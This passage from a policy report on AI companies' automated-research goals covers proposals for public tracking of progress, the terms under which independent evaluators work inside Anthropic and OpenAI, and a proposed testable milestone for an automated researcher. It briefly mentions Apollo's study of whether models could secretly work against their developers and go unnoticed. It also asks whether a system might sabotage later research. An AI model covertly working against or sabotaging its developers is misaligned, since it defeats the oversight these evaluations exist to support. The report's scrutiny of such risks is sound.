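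Still, their case concerns the goals of a whole research community, and a single company can reasonably concentrate on one goal. The objection becomes more serious if all the companies with the most computing power choose the same goal, because universities can't afford to pursue the alternatives on a similar scale. A narrower term can also become vague, a possibility Willison pointed to when he called recursive self-improvement OpenAI's "new AGI".

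### Public tracking and outside evaluators

AI companies hold most of the evidence about automated research, and CSET wants better public access to it. Sarma and colleagues describe a collective action problem, in which each company hesitates to publish figures that its rivals keep secret. A legal requirement would remove the disadvantage of publishing alone. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. No such general requirement was publicly known by late November.

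Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments for figures that are too sensitive to publish. Governments could then release totals for the industry. This would let companies report how they divide their computing power without helping competitors, but the public would have to trust the government's interpretation of the figures.

The other main proposal, to have evaluators work inside the companies, advanced quickly in the autumn. Amodei committed Anthropic to it on 12 September, and Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September, leaders of six technology companies signed a White House document that included working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes these steps as voluntary and the document as a sign that regulation was not coming for now.

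The companies and evaluators then negotiated over who would control the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking, as of 5 October, strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

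On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had started work there. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data or exchanges with lawyers, and they usually can't see how the models are designed. METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent. Anthropic can remove only information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

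Other evaluators have weaker terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is at the bottom and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

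OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

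By then, relations between OpenAI's staff and evaluators had become a sensitive subject. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. It also quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asking who will pay evaluators if the companies don't.

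The March 2028 milestone still has no designated judge. Nobody has publicly asked embedded evaluators to decide whether an automated researcher exists, and OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and safeguards. The evaluators could see much of the evidence, though, and METR's November review of Anthropic included the pace of progress. They would also need a better test than the existing ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about a model outside the test setting.

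### A milestone that outsiders could resolve

The following specification is one way to make OpenAI's target testable. The numbers are illustrative, and other choices would be reasonable if OpenAI published them well before the deadline.

| Term | Specification |
|---|---|
| Projects | 40 unpublished questions in machine learning, at least ten of them about alignment. Each took a human team four to eight months of combined working time. An independent panel draws them at random from a pool of 200 after OpenAI has frozen the system. |
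| Comparison | The human team's paper on the same question |
| Human help | A two-page brief for each project, then at most two hours of staff time to fix access and equipment. No advice on ideas, methods or conclusions. |
| Budget | 30 days and $50,000 per project, including AI use at list prices and computing power for experiments |
| Judges | Three specialists per project who have no financial ties to OpenAI and don't know which paper is AI's. Another team repeats the main experiment. |
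| Success rate | A project succeeds if two judges rate AI's paper at least as good as the human one and the main result holds up. The system needs 20 successes out of 40. |
| Date | OpenAI submits the system by 31 March 2028, and the panel reports by 30 September. OpenAI gets one attempt. Any safety pause that evaluators endorse extends the deadline by the same length. |

The questions are unpublished, as in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, so that the system can't look up the answers. The pool should include projects on which the human team found nothing, or the system could assume that every question has a positive answer. An editor would put both papers into the same format, though judges might still recognise the AI's writing. The project budgets total $2 million, and 120 reviews at two days each would take 240 days of specialists' time.

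The number of projects matters because a weak system can be lucky. If results on different projects are independent, a system that succeeds on 35 per cent of projects on average would have a 25 per cent chance of passing a test with ten projects and a pass mark of five. With 40 projects and a pass mark of 20, its chance would fall to about 4 per cent, while a system that averages 65 per cent would pass about 98 per cent of the time. Limiting the test to one attempt matters just as much, because if OpenAI could secretly repeat the 40-project test on fresh projects, the weaker system would have a roughly even chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts.

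A pass would be good evidence that the system could carry out substantial research projects with very little help. It would not show that the system could decide which questions were worth asking, since the panel supplies them. Letting the system choose its own questions would test this better, but judges might need years to find out whether it had chosen well.

The test would also miss research on the largest models. A budget of $50,000 doesn't cover a leading training run, and OpenAI may not show outside judges the ideas that matter most to it. OpenAI's research could therefore be highly automated even if the system failed the test. It could also be slow to change even if the system passed, because OpenAI lacked chips or limited the agents' access. Even 40 good papers wouldn't show whether the system would sabotage a later one, who would control it, or what would happen to the researchers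 whose work it could do.
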